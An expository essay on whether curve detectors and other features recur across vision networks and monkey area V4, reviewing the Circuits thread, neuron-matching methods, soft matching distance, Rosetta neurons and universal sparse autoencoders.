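The Circuits group's evidence that other networks form curve detectors is mainly pictures. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues showed curve neurons from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1, and wrote that such neurons exist in "every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined". They didn't say how many models they had examined, which ones they would call trivial, or how many curve neurons each model had.

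Olah and colleagues admitted that this fell short of their own standard of proof, which requires characterising the same feature and finding the same weight structure in several models. They had characterised the curve neurons and their weights in InceptionV1, but for the other three networks they offered only pictures.

The requirement about weights also needs to specify what to compare when deciding whether two circuits are the same. InceptionV1 builds its main curve detectors with 5×5 filters, and the arc of positive weights is visible in a single grid. VGG19 has only 3×3 filters, so it would need at least two layers to assemble an arc of that size. Multiplying the weights of successive layers, as the group did for InceptionV1's bottlenecks, would give grids of similar size, but it would also ignore more ReLUs.

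### The comparison that didn't appear

The Circuits group began one paper on curve neurons and then split it into three, on the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and their counterparts in other models. The first came out in 2020 and the second, *Curve Circuits*, in January 2021. None of the nine articles in Distill's index for the thread compares curve detectors between models, although the index still has a notice to expect more. Work on high-low frequency detectors got further, since the article about them at least factored the weights in other networks.

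OpenAI also released Microscope, a collection of visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models that interpretability researchers often study. Microscope made it easy to look for curve-like neurons across these networks. But similar visualizations only suggest that two neurons match, and confirming it would still require showing both neurons the same drawn curves and tracing their weights.

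### A branch for curves

Browsing an early version of Microscope led the group to a different kind of regularity. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, described how neurons with related functions gather in the same branch of a layer. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The 30 include the ten curve detectors as well as double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. If training scattered features at random, each would have a one in five chance of ending up there, and the chance that all 30 did would be no more than

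$$\left(\frac{96}{480}\right)^{30}\approx 10^{-21}$$

This rules out random placement, but filter size could still explain the result. The 5×5 branch has the largest filters, which suit a shape as wide as a curve. Voss and colleagues replied that mixed3a has a 5×5 branch at the same scale, and it contains colour detectors but no curve detectors. This weakens the filter-size explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the curves detected in mixed3a are smaller and fit in smaller filters.

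The article's evidence from other networks is mostly about colour. AlexNet's designers split its first layers in two to train it on two processors. One half learned black-and-white edge filters and the other learned colour detectors. Voss and colleagues found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they trained on photographs of scenes from Places.

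They also looked for the division in a network without the split. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second appeared to separate fine detail from coarse. They then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches divided by both colour and fineness. This is a better test than collecting examples, because the weights of one network suggested what would happen in another.

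For curves, the article has only a remark that branches specialising in curve detection seem "quite common" in other models. The group had carefully characterised just one such branch, in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extends the idea of branch specialisation to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, but only within InceptionV1.

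*Branch Specialization* also gives advice on finding curve detectors in residual networks such as ResNetV2-50. In these networks, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later blocks take as input. Voss and colleagues treat the blocks as parallel branches and expect the stream to mix many features, so a search for single curve neurons should start inside the blocks.

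### Curves in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports the most detailed search for curve detectors outside convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them by attention, which lets each patch draw on any other. Its design doesn't force it to apply one small filter at every position, so a curve detector there would be better evidence for universality than another one in a convolutional network.

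The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and sorted about 6,600 of the learned features by hand. In the second layer of a transformer trained on labelled images, they found features that respond to curves. They drew curves at many angles and curvatures, recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle, and plotted the results as the Circuits group had done. Each feature preferred one angle, and together the features covered all 360 degrees. A feature that detected only straight lines would respond about equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, so a single preferred angle is evidence that a feature detects curves.

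However, these features are more like the small curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a, and are probably not counterparts of the mixed3b neurons. The researchers drew each curve inside a single patch, which in this transformer is 16 pixels wide. An arc with radius $r$ that spans a width $w$ departs from a straight line by about $w^2/8r$. For the 60-pixel radius that mixed3b neurons prefer, that is 256/480, or about half a pixel. Any drawing that looked curved within a patch must have bent much more tightly. The plots also keep only the best response at each angle, so they don't show how much curvature a feature needs.

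Features in the first layers depend on where the patch boundaries fall, which has no equivalent in InceptionV1. One detector for L-shaped corners fires when a corner fits inside a patch but not when the same corner spans several patches. Shifting the drawn curves by a few pixels would test whether the curve features have the same weakness.

The researchers also traced how one feature in the third layer, which responds to the upper half of a curve, gets its input. They scored the connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ by

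$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the activation they wanted to explain and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose that $u$ is 2 above its median, that raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and that raising $d$ by 1 raises $m$ by 3. The connection then scores 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The highest scores led from colour-contrast features to a line detector, from line detectors to a curve detector, and from lines and curves together to the chosen feature. The researchers called this "mechanistically similar" to InceptionV1.

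The order of the steps is similar, but the method can't show the most distinctive part of InceptionV1's circuit, the arc formed by the weights from line and early curve detectors. The position of each input matters in that arc, and the transformer study discards position by combining the scores over all patches. Its account also covers only features that build the curve up, not inhibition from curves facing the opposite way. The researchers tested their circuits thoroughly, but on ImageNet classes. On 1,500 images, this transformer's circuits scored 94% on their measure of how much of the class prediction a circuit reproduces.

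The 2020 claim was also about single neurons, whereas these are autoencoder features, which affects what the match means. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 outside participants found the transformer's neurons harder to interpret than its features. Heap and colleagues showed that autoencoders can find plausible features even in untrained language models, so a transformer with random weights would be a useful comparison here too.

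### Shape tuning in area V4

Neuroscientists were studying how the visual cortex responds to curves long before the Circuits thread. In monkeys, signals pass from V1, the first visual area, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to whole objects. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) recorded from 109 V4 cells in macaques while showing the animals 366 shapes made by systematically combining convex and concave pieces of outline.

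According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations*, which tests a model against the same recordings, every cell responded to very different shapes, and no cell preferred one overall shape. But for most cells, the shapes that produced a response had something in common at one position, such as a concave dent on the right. Pasupathy and Connor later reconstructed whole shapes from the combined responses of many such cells.

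Researchers describe this behaviour with the APC model, short for angular position and curvature. It treats a shape as a set of boundary pieces and predicts the cell's response as

$$R=k\,\max_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta_i-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}-\frac{(c_i-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the position of piece $i$ around the shape's centre and $c_i$ is its curvature, positive for a bulge and negative for a dent. The cell responds most strongly to a piece at position $\mu_\theta$ with curvature $\mu_c$, where its response is $k$. The two values of $\sigma$ set how quickly the response falls as a piece deviates from that position and curvature. The response depends only on the best-matching piece, so very different shapes can excite the same cell.

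The APC model doesn't quite describe mixed3b curve neurons, because it treats a bulge and a dent as opposite stimuli even when they share the same contour. An arc shaped like a closing parenthesis, for example, is a bulge if the object is on its left and a dent if the object is on its right. InceptionV1's curve neurons responded much the same whether a drawn curve was filled in or not, and the group's account of them doesn't address which side belongs to an object. Filling in first one side of the arc and then the other would show whether the neurons distinguish the two cases.

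Pasupathy and Connor also chose their 109 cells because preliminary tests suggested that they were sensitive to complex shapes. The recordings therefore show that some V4 cells are tuned to curvature, but not how common such cells are.

About fifteen months before "Zoom In", Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet the kind of shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had used, testing each unit as a physiologist would test a cell. Many units were selective for the curvature of a boundary, with selectivity that approached that of the best V4 examples, and they remained selective when the shape moved. For some of these units, mostly in the middle layers, the photographs that excited them most were also consistent with detecting the edges of objects.

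Pospisil and colleagues used a stricter test than "Zoom In", which relied on pictures, because they chose the stimuli in advance and measured responses to all of them. Their results support the idea that networks and brains both become selective for curved boundaries, but don't show that AlexNet's V4-like units are the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues pictured in the same network. Showing the same shapes to those curve detectors and to the ten in InceptionV1's mixed3b would be an easy way to find out.

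### Small models of monkey neurons

Recent work has come closer to explaining the mechanism behind V4 cells' responses by building models of the cells that are small enough to analyze in detail. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) comes from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, gives most of the detail.

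The researchers recorded about 50 neurons in each of 44 sessions with three monkeys, using about 78,000 photographs and other images. They trained a large model, with 60 million parameters, to predict the cells' responses from features of ResNet50, an image classifier. They then used its predictions to label 12 million images, trained a small network for each cell on those labels, and deleted filters from the small networks until the predictions became noticeably worse. The typical small model had 164 filters and about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large one. It explained 55% of the variation in a cell's responses after adjusting for noise, compared with 60% for the large model and 45% for ResNet50's features alone.

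Cowley and colleagues used the same optimisation that produces feature visualizations to synthesise images that each model predicted would evoke a strong response. Some of the images looked like curves, and others like edges, dots or textures. The researchers sorted them by eye, for illustration, so there is no count of curve cells. In tests on real neurons, the synthesised images drove the cells about 2.5 times as strongly as random photographs did. The best photographs from a bank of 500,000 did almost as well, at about 2.4 times, although the models had predicted clearly stronger responses to the synthesised images. An optimised image can therefore be a good guide to what a cell responds to even when the predicted response is too high.

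The small models had similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how the fourth layer combined them. One network with only 50 shared filters in each of its first three layers predicted the recorded cells nearly as well as networks with more. InceptionV1's curve detectors similarly draw on a shared set of lines and small curves, though most layered networks reuse early features to some extent.

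Cowley and colleagues worked out one mechanism in detail, that of a model that detects dots. They switched off the filters in its third layer one at a time and found that about 40 of the 54 mattered little for its preference for small dots. Among the rest, four responded to the four curved corners of a dot, and two inhibited the model when there were long edges. The four corner responses overlap and add up when the dot is small, but when it is large they fall in different places and the inhibition grows. InceptionV1 builds circle detectors from curve detectors arranged in a ring, so both models assemble a round shape from curved parts.

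Even so, this is the wiring of a model, and Cowley and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that experiments on V4 could test. The model's training labels also came from a network that started with ResNet50's features, so some of the model's resemblance to a classifier may come from ResNet50.

### Same tuning, different wiring

Most of the evidence that monkeys have curve detectors like InceptionV1's is about tuning, meaning which stimuli make a cell respond. Curve detectors with similar tuning can work by different mechanisms, as two hypothetical examples show, both much simpler than anything in a brain. The first adds the responses of three line detectors placed along an arc, each tilted to follow it, and fires only if all three do. The second subtracts the response of a long-line detector from that of a short-line detector.

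| Stimulus | Adds lines along an arc | Short line minus long line |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 | 1 |
| Long straight line | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Short straight line | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who used only the first three stimuli would conclude that the detectors were the same. The second works by endstopping, meaning that a cell responds less when a line extends too far. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations* proposes that V4 could encode curvature this way. The behavior of the model's cells was compatible with that of 75 of Pasupathy and Connor's 109 cells, those with the clearest preferences.

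*Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells* (2021) gives another reason for caution. It compares several models of the same recordings, and one of them, an older model called HMAX, can apparently be fitted to a curvature-tuned cell without its parts forming a recognisable curve.

If "the same feature" means the same tuning, macaques and InceptionV1 share a preference for curved boundaries but differ in which side is the object. That is enough for the first half of the universality claim, about features, and for the "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagined. It isn't enough for the second half, about circuits, or for predicting how a cell will respond to an unusual stimulus, like the short line in the table.

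Comparing single neurons may also be the wrong approach. Fel and colleagues, who found a single group of directions for curve orientation in InceptionV1, broke that representation down into waves that repeat once, twice or more as a curve turns through a full circle. The first three account for 89% of the variation (59%, 18% and 12%). A neuron that reads the first two would respond to a curve at angle $\theta$ roughly as

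$$r(\theta)=a\cos(\theta-\phi)+b\cos 2(\theta-\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is its preferred angle. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the response is 4 at the preferred angle and −2 for the opposite curve, which the ReLU turns into silence. With $a=1$ and $b=3$, it is 4 and 2, so the neuron has an echo. Two networks could therefore represent orientation in the same way and still have individual neurons that look different. Fel and colleagues liken the code to the one in V1 and V2, not V4, so even the choice of brain area depends on whether one compares single cells or whole representations.

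Odd side effects that networks share may be better evidence of shared wiring than shared preferences are, because fewer kinds of wiring would produce them. The best candidate is combing, an extra response to short lines perpendicular to a curve. The Circuits group saw it in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places. It also noted, as weak evidence, that one of the synthesised images that most strongly activated a macaque V4 neuron was a circle with lines sticking out. If combing comes from a shortcut in the circuit, as the group suggested it might, networks that share it probably share the shortcut. If it comes from training on photographs of clocks and wheels, it is little evidence of shared wiring. Training a network on images without such objects would help separate the two explanations. The group also left open whether combing survives in adversarially robust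 networks, which are trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

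## Matching features across networks by measurement

The comparisons of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors started from features that researchers had already named, so they left out the networks' other neurons. Researchers can also compare networks without naming features first. They show the same images to two networks and measure which neurons respond alike, or they train one sparse autoencoder to describe several networks at once. These methods cover whole layers and count the matches, but a match doesn't reveal what either neuron detects.

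### Matching neurons by correlation

To compare neuron $i$ in network A with neuron $j$ in network B, researchers record both neurons over many images and positions and compute the correlation

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations at the same place in the same image, $\mu$ is a neuron's average activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Correlation ignores scale, so two neurons can match perfectly even if one always fires twice as strongly. Here is an invented example with five image patches, three neurons in A and two in B.

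| Neuron | Left curve | Right curve | Fur | Straight line | Sky | Correlation with B1 | Correlation with B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.97 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| B1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | | |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | | |

A1 and B1 are each other's best partners, and so are A2 and B2. A3, which prefers straight lines, correlates best with B1 (0.52), but B1 correlates more strongly with A1. A3 therefore has a match if several neurons may share a partner, but not if only mutual best partners count. The number of neurons counted as shared depends partly on the matching rule.

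Two neurons can also correlate highly while detecting different things, as in Olah and colleagues' example of fur and dogs' bodies. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patches show a dog's furry body and another 10 show some other fur. The body detector fires for 100 patches and the fur detector for 110. If each neuron is simply on or off, their correlation is 0.95, the same as for A1 and B1. On a set made up half of fur rugs and half of hairless dogs, it would be −1. Telling the two detectors apart requires images that show fur and dogs separately, just as the drawn curves showed curves without clocks to test neurons that might have been detecting clocks. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because fur and dogs mostly appear together in those too.

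### Three strengths of the claim

Two networks can be alike in three ways, and evidence for a weaker likeness doesn't establish a stronger one.

| Claim | What the networks share | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | Whatever one layer distinguishes, the other distinguishes too, in some combination of its neurons | Predict one layer from the other, or compare how far apart each places the same images |
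| Same features | The same individual detectors | Match neurons, or features from an autoencoder, one to one |
| Same circuits | The same detectors, built from the same parts | Match features in successive layers and compare the weights between them |

Suppose network A has a fur neuron $x$ and a curve neuron $y$, which vary independently and by the same amount. Network B has one neuron equal to $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and another equal to $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. Adding and subtracting B's neurons recovers $x$ and $y$, so the networks contain the same information. But no neuron in B has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in A.

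The fur detector still exists in B as a direction, which is enough to make it a feature under the definition in "Zoom In". But every other weighted combination of $x$ and $y$ also exists as a direction. Successfully predicting one layer from another therefore can't show which directions a network uses. The universality claim of 2020 was about features and circuits, and evidence for shared information is weak evidence for shared features.

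### Networks that differ only in their random start

Training starts from random weights, so the simplest test of universality is to train the same network twice from different starting points. Five years before the Circuits thread began, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet this way. All four classified about 59% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another copy.

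| Layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst matches in the first layer had correlations of around 0.3. Matching by mutual information, a more general measure of statistical dependence, gave mostly the same pairs. Li and colleagues didn't name the matched neurons, so it is unclear whether the high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet's second layer had counterparts.

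Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron in one copy from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. On average, predicting a first-layer neuron took 4.7 neurons from the other copy, and predicting a second-layer neuron took 2.5. This suggests that small groups of neurons represent the same information in both copies but divide it differently. For instance, one copy might use six neurons for faces and the other five, leaving one neuron without a match. The predictions were poor for the three deeper layers even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't explain why.

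The results support the claim that the copies share features in part of the early layers and share information in somewhat more of them. For deeper layers, they don't show whether the copies had learned different things or the prediction method failed.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared networks without matching neurons. They trained ten copies each of two small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. For every layer of each copy, they measured how differently it responded to each pair of 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances. They defined the consistency between two copies as the squared correlation between their lists of distances. Shuffling or rotating the neurons barely affects this measure, so a low score can't be due to the copies dividing the same information among neurons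 in different ways.

The copies were very similar in the first layer and diverged with depth. Consistency fell to 44% in one network and 71% in the other, although the copies of each network were about equally accurate. Training on completely different photographs of the same categories reduced consistency by a similar amount. Among ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest, at 62%, in the first layer after the convolutional ones.

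Most of the disagreement came from individual images within a category. In the last layer of the network with 44% consistency, the distances between categories' average responses were 88% consistent. The copies had learned much the same arrangement of categories but placed particular cats or trucks differently, and the training task does little to constrain those placements.

This is evidence against a strong version of shared information, at least in later layers. But distances can differ even when the information is the same. If one copy represented fur twice as strongly as another, its distances would change even though a weighted sum could still convert one set of responses into the other.

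The early layers, where the thread's two main examples are, look much more alike by this measure. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* cites Mehrer and colleagues' AlexNet results and puts third-layer consistency above 95%. Yet in Li and colleagues' networks, 63% of third-layer neurons had no close partner. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and somewhat different versions of AlexNet, but it suggests that two copies can arrange images almost identically while most of their neurons differ.

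### Shared axes or only a shared space

If only the overall arrangement mattered, the choice of neurons would be arbitrary, and any rotation of a layer's activations would do equally well. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this. They needed a score that depends on individual neurons and also works for networks of different sizes. Theirs is

$$s=\max_{P}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

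where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between two neurons and $P_{ij}$ is the share of the match assigned to that pair. Every neuron in a network gets the same total share, and no share can be negative. In the example with five patches, each of A's three neurons has a share of 1/3 and each of B's two neurons has a share of 1/2. The best plan gives all of A1 to B1 and all of A2 to B2, and splits A3 between them, for a score of 0.65. Averaging the best correlation for each neuron in A would give 0.81, because A3 could share B1 with A1 at no cost. That simpler average can make a very wide network look similar to everything.

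Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's activations step by step towards a random set of axes and recalculated the score each time. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas it would not have changed if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, for copies of one network with different random starts, for two architectures, and for networks trained on two sets of photographs.

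Individual neurons are therefore more alike across networks than expected by chance. Khosla and Williams suggest that the reason may be the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, so a rotated layer would no longer compute the same thing. Their finding is consistent with the missing partners that Li and colleagues reported, since neurons can be more alike than chance on average even if many have no partner.

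They also found that looser measures can hide real differences. When they used weighted sums of network units to predict human brain scans, image classifiers did about equally well for three separate streams of the visual system. The soft matching score was higher for the stream that researchers associate with recognising objects, as one would expect of networks trained to classify objects.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes that networks share axes because a sufficiently hard task leaves so little freedom that performing it equally well is enough to give them matching neurons. The four copies trained by Li and colleagues were within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy, yet 92% of the neurons in their fourth layer had no close partner. The theory concerns minimal solutions, though, and ordinary trained networks need not be minimal.

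Superposition is another possible explanation for the missing partners. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) considers two networks that have the same features but mix them into neurons differently. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its counterpart mixes $n$ independent features equally, their correlation is $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. A neuron that mixes more than four features would therefore fall below the threshold in the table from Li and colleagues. Two mixed neurons can also correlate weakly with each other. If one combines features 1 and 2 and the other combines features 2 and 3, their correlation is only 0.5.

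To see whether this happens in training, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks, starting from different random weights, to store up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even when both networks had learned the same features, they usually arranged them differently across their neurons, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a similar mixture. Replacing the neurons with features from sparse autoencoders trained separately on each network raised the matching score sharply for 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for 8 neurons, perhaps because those two networks had learned fewer features in common. The replacement also raised scores in the deep layers of networks with the same architecture trained on ImageNet from different random weights.

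The small networks show that neuron matching can badly underestimate how many features two networks share. It is less clear how much of the shortfall in real networks this explains. Cammarata now doubts that superposition is common in InceptionV1, and if it is uncommon, unmatched neurons in similar networks need another explanation. Two autoencoders might also agree partly because both recover structure already in the photographs, the concern Heap and colleagues raised with their untrained language models.

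### Neurons shared by classifiers and image generators

Most of the networks in these experiments were closely related. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher, 2023) compared eight models with much less in common: an ordinary classifier, three models trained on photographs without labels, one trained on images and captions, and three GANs, a type of network that generates images.

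The researchers generated 1,600 images with a GAN and showed them to the other models. They resized the activation maps to the same grid and correlated every channel in the GAN with every channel in each of the other models, regardless of layer. They kept a pair only if each channel was among the other's five strongest matches, and kept a GAN channel only if it had such a match in every model. Finally, they grouped GAN channels that responded alike.

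About 50 shared concepts typically remained for a given set of images, including object contours, colours, shading and parts such as heads and hands. These matches support the claim of shared features more strongly than a comparison of two copies of the same model would, because the models differed in architecture and in the tasks they had learned. But 50 is a small number for models with thousands of channels, and the named examples don't include curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors.

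The paper also includes an example of the confound that worried Olah and colleagues. In a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched "tongue" neurons in a GAN and a self-supervised network both fired where the tongue would normally be, so they were evidently responding to something other than a visible tongue. The obvious next step would be to test them on images that separate tongues from mouths.

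The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided this problem by using newer diffusion models that need only one step. They compared these with vision transformers from three families, at sizes from roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images for each pair of models. This time they kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match.

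The number of shared neurons grew with the average number of neurons $x$ in the two models, approximately as

$$N_{\text{shared}}=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the models do. With $\alpha=0.6$, for example, models with 15 times as many neurons would have about five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall to about a third of what it was. Language models followed a similar pattern.

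Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches, with no trend by size. This control is important because the matching rule has no minimum correlation and could have produced pairs by accident. For one pair of models, they also compared matching on real photographs and generated images. The generated images gave about 93% as many matches, and the two sets overlapped substantially.

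The shared neurons were also easier to describe. Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a language model that reads images, the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. In larger networks, it answered yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest. As a check, they asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used strongly activating images and random images from the bottom half of the neuron's range, so it is weak evidence about moderate activations.

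Dravid and colleagues propose that a network gives its most useful features their own neurons and mixes the rest in ways that depend on the particular network. Curve detectors fit this account in one respect, because edges and curves are useful for almost any visual task. However, the account assumes superposition, and other processes could produce the same growth curve. DINOv3 was also an exception and showed no clear trend, which they tentatively attribute to constraints that its training places on intermediate layers.

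### One set of features for several networks

Instead of matching features after the fact, researchers can force several networks to share them from the beginning. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the last layers of three vision transformers. DinoV2 had learned without labels, SigLIP from images with captions, and the third, called simply ViT, from ImageNet labels. At each training step, the autoencoder takes the activations of one randomly chosen model, converts them into a few active features out of 6,144, and uses those to reconstruct the activations of all three models. If $A^{(i)}$ is the chosen model's activations, $\Psi^{(i)}$ the encoder for that model and $D^{(j)}$ the directions for model $j$, training minimises

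$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

The method favours shared features by design, because a feature that helps to reconstruct all three models is more useful than one that helps with only one. Some sharing is therefore to be expected, and the amount of sharing is more informative than the fact that it occurs.

Thasarathan and colleagues first measured whether each feature fired equally often in all three models. A feature scores 1 if it does and 0 if it fires in only one model. A feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored at or near 1, and a second cluster scored around 0.6.

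A feature can fire equally often in all three models without firing in the same places, so they also counted joint firings, where the feature fires in all three models for the same image patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, joint firings made up 50–80% of the firings in any one model. The share was much lower for less important features. The features that mattered most for reconstruction tended to be shared by the models, with a correlation of 0.63 between importance and the number of joint firings.

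One shared feature responds to curves. The researchers optimised an image for each model to activate it, and all three images contained curves, but DinoV2 responded more strongly to large ones. Of these measured comparisons, this one comes closest to the thread's curve detectors. The match is loose, though, because the feature comes from the last layer of a transformer and was labelled from images, without a tuning curve for orientation.

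Thasarathan and colleagues then trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model separately and looked for the shared features in each autoencoder. They counted two features as the same if the angle between their directions was less than 60 degrees (a cosine similarity above 0.5).

| Model | Shared features also found by its own autoencoder |
|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% |
| DinoV2 | 26% |
| ViT | 38% |
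| Random directions | 0% |

The networks do share features, but most of the shared features didn't appear when the autoencoder was trained on only one model. The activations were the same in both cases, so the training objective must account for much of the difference. This complicates any claim that an autoencoder finds the features of a network. Part of the cause may be the one Bhalla and colleagues proposed for autoencoders trained on the same network. Two networks with the same ring of curve orientations could yield features that don't line up, and a low match between features would then understate how much the networks share.

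### Whether the circuits match

These studies all measure activations and do not compare circuits. Neurons with matching activations can have different inputs, as the two hypothetical curve detectors with the same tuning showed. Dravid and colleagues say that their shared neurons do not map all the computation that models share. Schubert and colleagues' factored weights for high-low frequency detectors are closer to a comparison of circuits than anything in the work on matching.

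Neuron matching could be the first step in comparing circuits across networks. Suppose that researchers have matched the neurons in two successive layers of networks A and B, so that neuron $i$ corresponds to $i'$ and neuron $j$ in the next layer corresponds to $j'$. They could then correlate the grid of weights from $i$ to $j$ in network A with the grid from $i'$ to $j'$ in network B. Repeating this for every matched pair and for randomly paired neurons would show whether the matched weights are more alike than expected by chance. Researchers could run the test without naming the features, and it would cover circuits that nobody has thought to look for.

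Missing partners would limit the test. In the networks of Li and colleagues, 63% of second-layer neurons and 37% of third-layer neurons had a partner above 0.5. If matches were spread evenly, only about 23% of the connections between those layers would have a partner at both ends. The test would work best in early layers, where most neurons match, but a network also has the fewest ways to build a detector there.

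Olah returned to universality in *Interpretability Dreams*, a 2023 essay written at Anthropic. Olah now thought it likely to be true "to at least some extent", and repeated the warning from "Zoom In" that some lessons might transfer between models while others have to be learned again. Olah also speculated that there are many universal circuits, each of which lowers a network's error by some amount, but did not compare weights to support this.

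In the essay, Olah argues that every universal feature gives researchers "a stable foothold in the future models we study". Measurements by Dravid and colleagues partly support this, since larger models contain more shared neurons and those neurons tend to be easier to describe. But shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of each larger model, so a catalogue of universal features could keep growing while covering a shrinking part of the networks researchers want to understand.
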